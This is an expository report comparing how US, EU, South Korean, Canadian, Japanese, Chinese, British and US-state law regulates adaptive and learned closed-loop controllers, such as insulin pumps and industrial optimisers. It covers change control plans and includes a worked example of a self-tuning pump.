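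Manufacturers should test the device under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, using some combination of bench tests, animals, simulated patients and clinical studies. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the real device in real time against a computer model of the patient, which can reveal hardware limits that a pure simulation leaves out. Hand-written rules also need evidence. If a clinical study used a table to adjust an infusion once an hour, a controller that applies the same table more often may affect patients differently, and the manufacturer should examine the difference.

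The guidance has no separate rules for controllers that adapt to the patient, but some of its general advice matters more for them. It recommends testing that the device meets its specifications across all combinations of its adjustable settings. For an adaptive controller, it makes sense to include the settings the software adjusts as well as those a person can change. The FDA also recommends validating the device for conditions throughout its expected period of use in a patient. A manufacturer following this advice would look for slow drift, which a short study can miss.

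The FDA states that the guidance isn't intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency before applying. It still asks them to describe the model, how they trained it and how well the patients in the data represent the intended users. The FDA asks these additional questions within the same review, and the answers don't change the device's legal category.

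Manufacturers who commented on the 2021 draft mostly wanted clearer scope and more examples. Becton Dickinson asked the FDA to include systems that control body temperature, GE Healthcare wanted the guidance to mention sensors whose calibration drifts, and Medtronic wanted it to mention sensor failure (Eglovitch, 2022, *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices*). The FDA accepted all three suggestions (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*). It did not adopt GE's request for a standard format for analysing user errors, or Medtronic's request for a note on what does not count as a physiologic variable. None of the requests that Eglovitch describes concerned learning or adaptation.

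### The class for insulin controllers

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the class II rule for software that doses insulin, 21 CFR 862.1356. The rule covers devices that automatically calculate drug doses from glucose and other measurements and command a connected pump to deliver them. It applies whether or not a device uses AI, and it doesn't distinguish between fixed and adaptive controllers.

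The rule originated with Control-IQ. By law, any new type of device starts in class III, whatever its risk. In July 2019, Tandem filed a De Novo request asking the FDA to put Control-IQ in a lower class, and the FDA agreed that December. Other manufacturers can now use the 510(k) route by comparing their controllers with one already in the class.

In exchange for this easier route, every controller in the class must meet requirements called special controls. The manufacturer needs clinical data that represent the intended users, and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. It must specify the performance required of connected sensors and pumps, and show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence supports that use. If the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must also collect data after sale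 to look for rare harm.

The special controls also require a log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and connection problems. This minimum list doesn't include the controller's estimates and gains, so a self-tuning pump could meet the requirement without recording a wrong estimate of its wearer's sensitivity to insulin. The 2023 guidance also recommends logging the system's variables and parameters, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

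The iLet bionic pancreas is an example of an adaptive controller in the class. The FDA (2023) cleared its dosing software in May 2023 as substantially equivalent to Control-IQ. The software runs three adaptive algorithms side by side, for background insulin, corrections and meals. Its manufacturer, Beta Bionics, calls this "lifelong adaptive learning", and the FDA said when announcing the clearance that the algorithm "learns over time". Unlike Control-IQ, the iLet needs no programmed rates or ratios. The FDA accepted this difference and put the iLet through the same process as any other controller in the class.

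Some of the iLet's limits are tighter than Control-IQ's. It can deliver up to 11.5 units of background insulin an hour, compared with 15 for Control-IQ, and up to 3 units in one automatic sensor-based correction, compared with 6. These caps apply whatever the algorithms have learned, but they protect young children less. A six-year-old may need only about 15 units a day, so an hour at the maximum rate would be dangerous. For young children, clinical evidence that the algorithm doses appropriately matters more than the cap.

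Comparing an adaptive controller with a non-adaptive one also reveals little about the risks of adaptation itself, and the iLet's 13-week trial was short for software meant to keep adapting for years. As in Europe, data collected after sale therefore matter more for adaptive controllers than for fixed ones.

### Devices that need full approval

Premarket approval is more demanding than a 510(k) because the manufacturer can't rely on similarity to an older product. After approval, the manufacturer generally needs the FDA to approve a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness.

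Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulator went through this process. The FDA approved the adaptive mode in February 2025 as an addition to a stimulator that already had premarket approval. The stimulator is a fixed controller despite its name, while the iLet, which changes its own settings, went through the less demanding process. The stimulator needed full approval because it is a class III brain implant, regardless of whether it learns.

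The FDA has reviewed one family of algorithms through both processes. In 2023 it gave premarket approval to Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, a complete insulin system. In August 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared the system's dosing algorithm, SmartGuard, which adapts continually to its wearer, as a separate class II controller equivalent to Control-IQ. SmartGuard moved to the lighter process because Medtronic presented it as software that works with compatible sensors and pumps, and the FDA had by then created a class for such software.

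European law puts all these insulin controllers in its highest risk class. US and European requirements differ less than the classes do, because the US special controls also require clinical data. Medtronic supported SmartGuard with a study of more than 200 people, but used simulated patients to show that the algorithm would work equally well with a second sensor.

### From "locked" algorithms to planned changes

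The FDA began to discuss learning devices as a separate problem in a 2019 discussion paper on software that uses AI and machine learning. The paper distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from "adaptive" ones, which change through a defined learning process. It proposed letting manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, along with their methods for controlling the risks of those changes.

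The paper treated adaptive algorithms largely as a future challenge, because the AI software the FDA had authorised was typically locked. But Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the agency had approved in 2016, already updated its dosing based on the wearer's recent insulin use. The FDA had reviewed it as an insulin system, without needing to decide whether it was AI.

Congress wrote the idea of planned changes into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The device has to be safe and effective without those changes, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to fix an inadequate product later. Other manufacturers that use the device for comparison in a 510(k) must compare their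 product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan.

Section 515C applies to medical devices in general, but the FDA's most detailed advice on predetermined change control plans concerns AI. The December 2024 version covered AI generally, not just machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that this version applies to all three routes to market and describes when a change still needs a new submission.

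The three parts of a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Section 515C covers all devices, so a manufacturer can still propose a plan if its controller turns out not to be AI. The definition of AI mainly affects which guidance the manufacturer should follow.

In January 2025 the FDA also published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected their data, built and tested the model, checked its performance in different groups of patients, and will monitor it after sale. The FDA issued the draft for comment, and it isn't the agency's settled advice.

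Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's rules on manufacturers' quality systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which European manufacturers also commonly use. The rules apply to every device, with or without AI. They require manufacturers to review and document design changes, including updates made under a plan, even when no new submission is needed.

### A plan for the simplified pump

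The self-tuning pump from the earlier examples shows what a plan might contain. The pump sets its gain K to 0.5 divided by its estimate of insulin sensitivity b, and caps K at 9. Suppose the manufacturer expects a constant slightly larger than 0.5 to control glucose better, and wants permission to change it after sale.

A larger constant helps on an ordinary day, when b is 0.1 and the estimate is right, but it makes the pump less tolerant of a wrong estimate. The table shows what happens if the wearer's sensitivity suddenly triples to 0.3, before the estimate is updated. The multiplier is then 0.9 − 0.3K, and the loop diverges if the multiplier falls below −1.

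| Constant | K | Where glucose normally settles (target 120) | Time to get 95% of the way there | Multiplier if sensitivity triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 130.0 | 20 minutes | −0.6 (stable) |
| 0.6 | 6 | 128.6 | 15 minutes | −0.9 (stable, but swings fade slowly) |
| 0.7 | 7 | 127.5 | 10 minutes | −1.2 (diverges) |

The manufacturer could write the following plan:

- **Change allowed:** The constant may rise from 0.5 to any value up to 0.6.
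- **Limit:** The estimator, the glucose target and the cap of 9 on K stay as they are.
- **Test:** The loop must remain stable when sensitivity triples. In a study of a size fixed in advance, time below 70 mg/dL must not rise by more than half a percentage point.
- **Release:** A thousand volunteers receive the update first, and the manufacturer monitors them for four weeks.
- **Rollback:** If their time below 70 mg/dL rises by more than the same half point, every pump returns to 0.5.

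The risk assessment should describe the benefit as small. Glucose would settle 1.4 mg/dL closer to the target, five minutes sooner. But the loop would stay stable only if the true sensitivity were less than about 3.2 times the estimate, down from 3.8 times. An FDA reviewer could reasonably ask whether the benefit justifies the smaller stability margin.

A constant of 0.7 would fail the test and is also outside the plan. The manufacturer would need a new 510(k) because the change clearly could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's clearance letter for SmartGuard warns that skipping a required submission makes a device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell.

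Rolling back this pump is simple because it recalculates K from the current estimate and the old constant. An online-learning controller is harder to roll back because its weights adapted while the new version was running and may not suit the old one. The manufacturer could save a copy of the weights before the update, but the wearer's body may have changed since then.

### Adaptation is not an update

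When the simplified pump lowers K for a wearer who has become more sensitive to insulin, its manufacturer needs neither a change control plan nor a new submission, because the FDA cleared a pump that adjusts K in this way. The manufacturer does need one or the other to change the constant from 0.5 to 0.6, because that alters the rule every pump uses to adjust K. The AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance can cover both kinds of change, but US law uses change control plans only for updates to the design.

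The distinction works well if the cleared design limits what the controller can learn. Without such limits, an online-learning controller could learn to behave in ways the FDA never assessed, even without an update from its manufacturer. Retraining the algorithm centrally and sending it to every pump would be a design update, even if the process were automatic.

Recent clearances of insulin controllers show how separate the two things are in practice.

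| Controller | Adapts to the wearer? | Date of clearance | What its change control plan covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | Yes | September 2023 | No plan |
| Control-IQ+ | No | 2025 | Adding compatible insulins to the label |
| SmartGuard | Yes | August 2025 | Adding and rechecking connected pumps and sensors |
| Omnipod 6 | Yes | June 2026 | No plan |

FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2023) records that the iLet's September clearance did not include a plan. The FDA records the same for the Omnipod 6 algorithm, which it cleared eight weeks after receiving the application. That algorithm adapts to the wearer's insulin history, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA clearances.

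The two plans in the table deal with compatibility with other insulins, pumps and sensors, not with learning. Tandem Diabetes Care's *510(k) Summary* (2025) explains that Tandem can update the Control-IQ+ label once the FDA has cleared a compatible pump for another insulin. Medtronic's plan for SmartGuard sets out tests that a new pump or sensor must pass before the algorithm can work with it. Medtronic prepared this plan under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, not the guidance for AI. In February 2026, the FDA authorised a plan along with a further SmartGuard clearance.

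When a manufacturer wants to change the dosing itself, it may still have to apply again. Insulet applied again to give Omnipod 5 users a lower glucose target of 100 mg/dL. It ran no new clinical study, and Innolitics reports that the evidence came from 125 simulated patients and the records of 32,332 users. In the simulations, time in range rose from 63.4% with the 110 mg/dL target to 65.9% with the new one, while time above range fell from 35.1% to 32.3%. Those figures imply that time below range rose from about 1.5% to 1.8%. A change with benefits and risks like these is a good candidate for outside review, whether or not the algorithm is AI.

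### The list of AI-enabled devices

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, most of which analyse medical images. It compiles the list largely by searching manufacturers' public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and it doesn't claim the list is complete.

This method can easily miss closed-loop controllers. Medtronic's summary for SmartGuard describes algorithms that "autonomously and continually adapt" to each person, but neither it nor Tandem's summary for Control-IQ+ mentions AI or machine learning. Whether a controller appears on the list may therefore depend on its manufacturer's choice of words.

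Leaving a device off the list has no legal effect, because the list creates no duties. But a researcher who used it to find every authorised device that changes in use could miss insulin controllers that adjust themselves every day.

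## How do other regimes draw the line?

US device law starts from what a controller is for, while the EU AI Act starts from how it was built. Most other countries combine the two. Their device and workplace laws cover a controller because of what it does, and newer AI laws or guidelines add duties if it counts as AI.

### Two shared definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU AI Act copies most of the wording. Under both definitions, a system counts as AI only if it infers how to generate its outputs, so any country that adopts the OECD's definition will face the same uncertainty as the EU about whether model predictive and self-tuning controllers qualify.

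The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, uses a narrower term. Its 2022 glossary defines a "machine learning-enabled medical device" as one that uses machine learning, wholly or partly, to achieve its medical purpose. A model predictive controller with a hand-built model falls outside this definition. The forum uses "continuous learning" for machine-learning training during use. An insulin pump that recalculates its wearer's insulin sensitivity with a classical formula could therefore change every day without clearly fitting either term.

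The IMDRF and OECD definitions are not binding. Canada uses the IMDRF's term, and South Korea's device regulator follows the IMDRF's glossary. South Korea's general AI law adapts the OECD definition, and China has its own.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning and judgment. It defines an AI system as an "AI-based system" that infers results with "various levels of autonomy and adaptability". Unlike the OECD's definition, the Act's compares AI with human abilities. The comparison doesn't help much in classifying controllers, since even a PID loop can replace the judgment of an operator turning a valve.

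The Ministry of Science and ICT's non-binding guideline for operators of high-impact AI, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, describes adaptability as a trait of systems based on machine learning. Such systems can change their own behaviour through contact with data, before or after deployment. An online-learning controller clearly has this trait, and a frozen learned controller arguably has it too, because training changed its behaviour before deployment. A self-tuning controller changes in use, but it has the trait only if its estimator counts as machine learning.

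The main safety duties in Korea's AI Basic Act apply to "high-impact" AI. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains that a system qualifies only if it is both used in a listed area and likely to have a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry to decide.

The listed areas include energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport, but not manufacturing in general. So a learned combustion controller in a power station could be high-impact, but the learned controller on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi would not be, even if the plant were in South Korea. The government can add areas by decree, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the ministry deliberately added none.

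*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials said high-impact AI means fully automated systems in critical sectors and that no domestic service yet qualified. This is narrower than the statutory definition, which doesn't mention full automation. If the ministry keeps to the officials' reading, closed-loop controllers are among the most likely candidates for regulation, because they act without anyone approving each command. An automated insulin pump built with machine learning would seem to qualify under either definition, since it is a medical device and a wrong dose can kill.

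The same reading favours software that leaves the last step to a person. Lee (2026), in *Strategic inflection point for healthcare companies*, says the government regulates diagnostic aids relatively lightly if they need a clinician's intervention. Lee, a lawyer, warns that courts will look at whether the clinician had real control, not just whether someone pressed an approval button. The warning applies equally to a boiler operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it.

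Providers of high-impact AI must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records for five years. The ministry says human oversight does not have to mean watching the system around the clock. Depending on the risk, a person may intervene constantly or only in exceptional cases. Intervening only in exceptional cases is realistic for a device that acts every few minutes.

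The act doesn't require approval before sale, so it has no procedure for changing an approved system. A change mainly affects who is responsible. A company that builds a product or service on another company's AI can rely on the developer's safety measures unless it makes a "significant change of function". The ministry judges whether a change is significant by considering performance, safety, purpose and context of use together. If a service company bought advisory software for boilers and sold it as an automatic controller, it would probably have to take its own safety measures.

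Plant owners may have no duties under the act. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the act excludes "users", meaning those who receive AI products or services. A power company that buys a learned controller to run its own boiler looks like a user, so the duties would stay with the supplier. The EU AI Act, by contrast, places some duties on organisations that use high-risk systems.

South Korea's enforcement is light for now. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and officials can fine only companies that ignore an order to correct a fault. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death.

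### Medical devices in South Korea

South Korea has a separate law for digital health products, the Digital Medical Products Act, in force since 24 January 2025. It covers devices that rely on software as well as those that use AI, so it can also cover a conventional dosing algorithm. Whether a device counts as AI still affects what its maker must do. The *Guidance on the Review and Approval of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Medical Devices* (2023), issued and since revised by the device regulator, MFDS, applied to machine learning that diagnoses, manages or predicts disease. Its examples were decision-support and image-reading software, though an algorithm that doses insulin arguably also manages a disease.

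The act has a separate article on changes. Its rules once applied to any change after approval but now apply only to major ones, according to Kwon (2025), in *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea*. Kim (2025), in *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea*, reports that the regulator has also introduced predetermined change control plans like those in the US. Both reforms concern changes that a manufacturer makes, not the daily adjustments of an adaptive pump.

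Kim also describes a more permissive route for companies that the regulator certifies as having good systems for governing and securing AI. These companies can put products that are hard to assess individually into use and have them evaluated later. That may suit software that sorts scans for a radiologist. It is harder to justify for an insulin pump, because the first evidence of a fault could be severe low blood sugar.

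South Korea has avoided the EU's dispute over double regulation of medical devices. A manufacturer that complies with the Digital Medical Products Act is treated as having met the AI Basic Act's requirements where the two laws overlap. MedTech Europe wants a similar result in the EU. Korean legislators achieved it while keeping medical devices on the AI Basic Act's list of high-impact areas.

### Canada, Japan, China and the United Kingdom

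Canada's Medical Devices Regulations refer to closed loops directly. They sort devices into classes I to IV, and a device that gives a drug in a potentially hazardous way is normally in class III. If the device also controls a patient's treatment through a closed loop, it moves up to class IV, the highest. Like the EU's Rule 22, this rule applies to any kind of algorithm.

Health Canada's guidance of February 2025 sets additional expectations for class II to IV devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers should describe the training data, the testing and how they will monitor performance after sale. They can also propose a predetermined change control plan for changes that keep the device within its intended use. Without a plan, a significant change to a class III or IV device requires an amended licence. The guidance therefore lets a manufacturer plan ahead for retraining a network,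 but not for revising a hand-written dosing formula, even if the effect on patients is the same.

Japan's scheme for planned changes, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), is open to medical devices generally. Since September 2020, a manufacturer can ask the authorities to confirm a change plan in advance, then make the planned changes by notifying them rather than seeking a new approval for each. The maker of the simplified pump could therefore seek permission to raise the constant from 0.5 to 0.6 without first arguing about whether the pump is AI.

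Japan's general AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, doesn't classify AI by risk or impact (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025), so it has no high-risk category that could include controllers. A voluntary guideline on the reliability of AI in plant safety, which three government bodies published in 2020, is more relevant to industry. It covers machine learning in petrochemical and similar plants, including its use to optimise operation, and considers both the learned component and the protection around it. Plant safety law applies whichever controller the owner chooses.

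China's medical regulator published its main guideline on AI devices in 2022. It covers devices that use AI on "medical device data" for a medical purpose. Glucose sensor readings count as such data, so the guideline probably covers a learned insulin controller.

The Chinese guideline also has the most specific test for changes. If a manufacturer alters the algorithm or its structure, the update normally counts as major and needs a new review. If the manufacturer only adds training data, the update is major when performance on the same test set differs significantly from performance at the last registration. Comparing each update with the registered version can reveal a gradual decline. If five successive updates each reduced a network's detection of meals by one percentage point, each loss might be too small to notice, but the fifth version would be five points below the registered one.

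Under the guideline, manufacturers of systems that learn in use should keep the self-learning function switched off, or at least out of clinical use, and put improvements through the normal change procedure. That would exclude an online-learning controller. It is harder to say whether it would also exclude self-tuning pumps, whose adjustments are part of the treatment. A sensible reading would limit the restriction to machine learning, but then a pump's legal position would depend on whether its estimator counted as AI.

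Great Britain's device rules still derive from older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 22, so an automated insulin pump normally stays in class IIb there. Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a reform programme for software and AI devices since 2021. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change control plans. The principles aren't binding, and the government intended to provide for such plans in new device regulations.

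The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators test how existing rules work for difficult AI products. The first round, which ended in 2025, included software for reporting on scans, predicting the course of lung disease and monitoring other AI systems in hospitals, but no closed-loop controllers. The monitoring work is still useful for controllers, because a hospital has to notice when a frozen algorithm no longer suits its patients.

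Industrial controllers in Britain come under general workplace safety law and, at sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, major-accident rules. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces both, expects employers to assess the risks of AI as they would any other risk at work.

### Industrial controllers in the United States

US federal workplace rules for hazardous plants also apply whether or not a plant uses AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety standard covers sites with more than set amounts of hazardous chemicals. The threshold for a flammable gas such as butadiene is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), less than a tenth of the amount at which the EU's Seveso III directive begins to apply.

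Under the standard, an employer must review a change to equipment, technology or procedures before making it, unless the change is a "replacement in kind". The employer must record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and train affected workers before start-up. Replacing a broken PID controller with an identical one needs no review, but replacing it with a neural network does. Installing a retrained version of the network that could move the valves differently should also require review.

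Coal isn't on the standard's list, so the standard usually doesn't cover a coal-fired boiler. The plant's owner still has a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, and state boiler codes may also apply. Both are less specific than the standard about changes to a controller.

State AI laws mostly concern problems other than closed-loop control. Colorado's 2024 act was written for AI that makes or heavily influences "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or health care. A pump that calculates the next dose doesn't decide whether its wearer may have treatment, and the act as passed also exempts systems that a federal agency such as the FDA has cleared. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026 while they kept debating its content. A later version would cover controllers only if it moved away from decisions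 about people's access to services.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, defines AI much as the OECD does and could cover a learned controller in a ventilator. It requires that patients be told AI is being used in their care, but it doesn't regulate how the controller is designed or tested.

Montana comes closest to regulating industrial control. A 2025 law, better known for protecting a "right to compute", requires a risk management policy when a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. A learned controller in a power station could qualify. But the operator writes the policy after putting the system into use, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The law doesn't require a policy for a conventional controller with the same control over the station.

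| Regime | What triggers the rules | Separate treatment of later changes? | Industrial controllers reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI in a listed area that could seriously affect life, safety or rights | No approval to amend; a major change of function can shift duties | Some, in energy, water, nuclear and transport |
| South Korea, Digital Medical Products Act | A medical purpose and digital technology | Yes, for major changes, with advance plans | No |
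| Canada, device law | A medical purpose; a hazardous closed loop is in the highest class | Yes; guidance offers advance plans for machine learning | No |
| Japan, device law | A medical purpose | Yes, advance plans with or without AI | No; voluntary guidance covers AI in plants |
| China, device law and AI guideline | A medical purpose; extra guidance for AI | Yes, with a performance test for retraining | No |
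| Great Britain, device and workplace law | A medical purpose, or a risk at work | Principles for advance plans, not binding | Yes, under workplace law |
| US workplace law | Hazards to workers, or set amounts of dangerous chemicals | Yes, at sites under the process safety standard | Yes, with or without AI |
| US state AI laws | Varies; Montana covers AI that controls critical infrastructure | No approval to amend | Rarely |

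## Where do these boundaries leave gaps or reach too far?

The table shows how the EU and US rules apply to five devices: two insulin pumps that differ only in their algorithm, a boiler optimiser, a chemical plant controller, and an insulin system that users build themselves. All are assumed to be new designs that go into use after 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules for products take effect.

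| Device | EU rule that decides | High-risk AI system? | US rule that decides | Fit with the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump with a self-tuning controller | Rule 22 of device law (class III) | Probably not | FDA's class II rule for insulin controllers | Good, except for records of the settings |
| The same pump with a frozen neural network | Rule 22, plus Article 6(1) of the AI Act | Almost certainly | The same class II rule | Good |
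| Learned optimiser on an industrial boiler | Article 6 of the AI Act, if the boiler needs a notified body | Probably, unless separate protection makes a failure harmless | State boiler codes and the employer's general duty | Good in the EU, uncertain in the US |
| Reinforcement-learning controller for a company's own chemical plant | Seveso III, above set amounts of dangerous substances | Almost certainly not | Process safety standard, above much smaller amounts | Good at large sites, weaker at small ones |
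| User-built insulin system | Probably none before use | Probably not | None before use, in practice | Poor |

### Two insulin pumps

The simplified pump from the earlier examples estimates its wearer's sensitivity to insulin and sets its gain by a formula. It is almost certainly a class III device in the EU and a class II device in the US, with clinical data required in both. Whether the AI Act also applies is much less certain. The pump is probably not an AI system, because its estimator is close to the linear regression that the European Commission excludes, but only a court can settle the point.

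If the maker replaces the estimator and formula with a neural network trained and frozen before sale, the device class and the hazard, a fatal overdose, stay the same. But in the EU the pump would almost certainly become a high-risk AI system, with extra requirements on training data, logs and oversight. FDA reviewers would also ask about the training data, but as part of their ordinary review.

The data requirements suit the network, because its behaviour comes from its training records, but the logging requirement would be more useful for the self-tuning pump than for the network. An investigator who has the glucose readings and the software version can recalculate every dose that a frozen network gave. For the self-tuning pump, the investigator also needs the gain in use at the time, or an unbroken record of readings since the pump was new. The log required by the AI Act would help with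 this, but the Act probably doesn't apply to that pump.

### A boiler and a chemical plant

A company sells a trained optimiser that sets the fuel and air for an industrial steam boiler. It is meant to save fuel, but a wrong setting could leave unburnt gas in the furnace, and the gas might then explode. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat such a system as a safety component because of what its failure could do. They refer to systems that "control or influence hazardous processes", and their examples of endangerment include causing a product to "enter or remain in an unsafe state". Large steam boilers normally need assessment by a notified body under EU pressure equipment law, so the optimiser is probably high-risk. The main way to avoid that classification is to have a separate system that reliably cuts off the fuel before a bad setting becomes dangerous.

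Selling the optimiser separately from the boiler doesn't avoid this result. Under the Commission's draft, AI supplied as an add-on, a software update or a remote service can also be high-risk. A boiler house the owner assembled on site is harder to classify. Pressure equipment law covers the boiler but not the whole installation, and the Commission notes that the AI Act doesn't extend product laws to anything they don't already cover. So the optimiser would have to qualify as a safety component of the boiler itself.

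If the boiler supplies district heating or a power station, the critical infrastructure rules may apply from December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives August 2028 as the start date for the new provisions on safety components. But the Omnibus sets different start dates for different groups of high-risk systems, so those provisions may already apply to infrastructure in December 2027. The outcome in the US is less predictable and depends mainly on state boiler codes and the employer's general duty to protect workers.

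Suppose a chemical company trains a controller by reinforcement learning and connects it to the valves of its own plant. The company is a provider under the AI Act even though it built the controller in-house, because the definitions in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) say that putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". But the controller isn't part of a product that needs a third-party assessment, and the Act's list of critical infrastructure doesn't include chemical plants.

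The controller is therefore almost certainly not high-risk. The company's main remaining duty under the AI Act is to support AI literacy among its staff, and the Omnibus specifies that the company does not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Major-accident law covers most of this gap, but not at smaller sites. A plant with 40 tonnes of butadiene is below the Seveso III threshold but well above the threshold of the US process safety standard. A US employer would have to review the new controller before connecting it, while a European employer would be subject mainly to general workplace safety law, which requires risk assessments but is less specific about changes to a controller.

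### Insulin systems that users build

People with diabetes have been building their own automated insulin systems since about 2013. *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open Source AID Systems*, from the US association of diabetes educators (ADCES), explains that users follow step-by-step instructions to load prebuilt software, which links an approved pump to an approved glucose sensor. Tens of thousands of people use these apps, although the FDA has not approved them.

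The best evidence comes from a 24-week randomised trial of 97 people aged 7 to 70. Of these, 44 used a version of the open-source app AndroidAPS, and 53 used a pump and sensor without automation. Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the app and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, though two people left the app group because of connection problems. The app group contributed only about 20 person-years, so by the 3/n rule the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as 15 per 100 person-years.

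Open-source systems also let researchers test uses that commercial makers don't recommend. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 73 adults used an open-source system for 12 weeks while announcing their meals. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue. Twelve weeks later, glucose was in range 66% of the time without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of 6.2 points, or about an hour and a half a day.

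*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke et al., 2026) compared young people in British Columbia who used open-source systems in everyday life with others who used Tandem's commercial pump, and found similar glucose control. The patients were not randomly assigned, and families who build their own systems may be more skilled or motivated than others, which would make the open-source systems look more effective than they are.

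These studies support the algorithms more than they support building a system at home. Everyone in the 97-person trial who used the app had the same modified version, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes in assembly or risky changes to the code. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised insulin systems after a report of an overdose that needed medical attention. That patient had combined an unauthorised dosing system with an illegally marketed glucose sensor, and the FDA did not identify in its notice which one caused the overdose. One report can't establish a rate of harm, but a low number of reports doesn't show that harm is rare, because a home-built app has no manufacturer with a duty to collect them.

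If a company sold an open-source insulin-dosing app in the EU, it would probably be a class III device. Downey, Quigley and colleagues (2023), in *Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery*, reach that result under either Rule 11 or Rule 22, because a wrong dose can kill, but they expect class IIb in Great Britain. If nobody sells the app, it is hard to say who has to comply. Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, describe a "regulatory gap". Volunteers in many countries write the code, which is hosted on servers outside the UK and the EU. British guidance covers open-source software that comes with full installation instructions, but doesn't make clear which contributor would be the manufacturer.

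The AI Act is unlikely to close that gap. People wrote the formulas in the best-known open-source algorithms, so the apps may not count as AI systems under the Act. Even if they do, the Act exempts open-source AI unless someone sells it or puts it into service as a high-risk system, and it exempts private users from deployers' duties. Someone who builds an app for personal use could conceivably be its provider, because using it oneself counts as putting it into service. But a provider must act under its own name or trademark, and a device that nobody supplies to anyone else probably needs no notified body.

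In the US, the FDA's 2019 warning called it illegal for companies to market unauthorised systems. It only advised patients against building them.

Ordinary liability law only partly fills the gap. Dickson and colleagues examined UK law and found no court decision on these systems. Some pump makers knowingly leave their communication protocols open, which makes home-built systems possible. This could make the pumps legally defective, though clear warnings might be enough of a defence. Courts may also find that users accepted the risk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so injured users could seldom use it to claim compensation from volunteer developers.

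Dickson and colleagues think a doctor is unlikely to be negligent for discussing user-built systems if the doctor explains the important risks and is honest about the limits of their own knowledge. Refusing supplies to a patient who already uses a pump and sensor, just to stop them automating the devices, could be negligent if the patient came to harm. A child's parents would have to show that the system served the child's best interests, and would probably need convincing evidence that it was at least as good as an approved alternative. *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025) extends the concern to pharmacists, describing the case of a user of a home-built system at a Canadian community pharmacy.

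A user-built system can also become an ordinary regulated product. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app for people aged six and over that the non-profit Tidepool developed from a community project. Tidepool says the app went through hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests before clearance. Sequel Med Tech has since launched the twiist, a pump that uses the software. The clearance doesn't cover apps that people build themselves from the public code.

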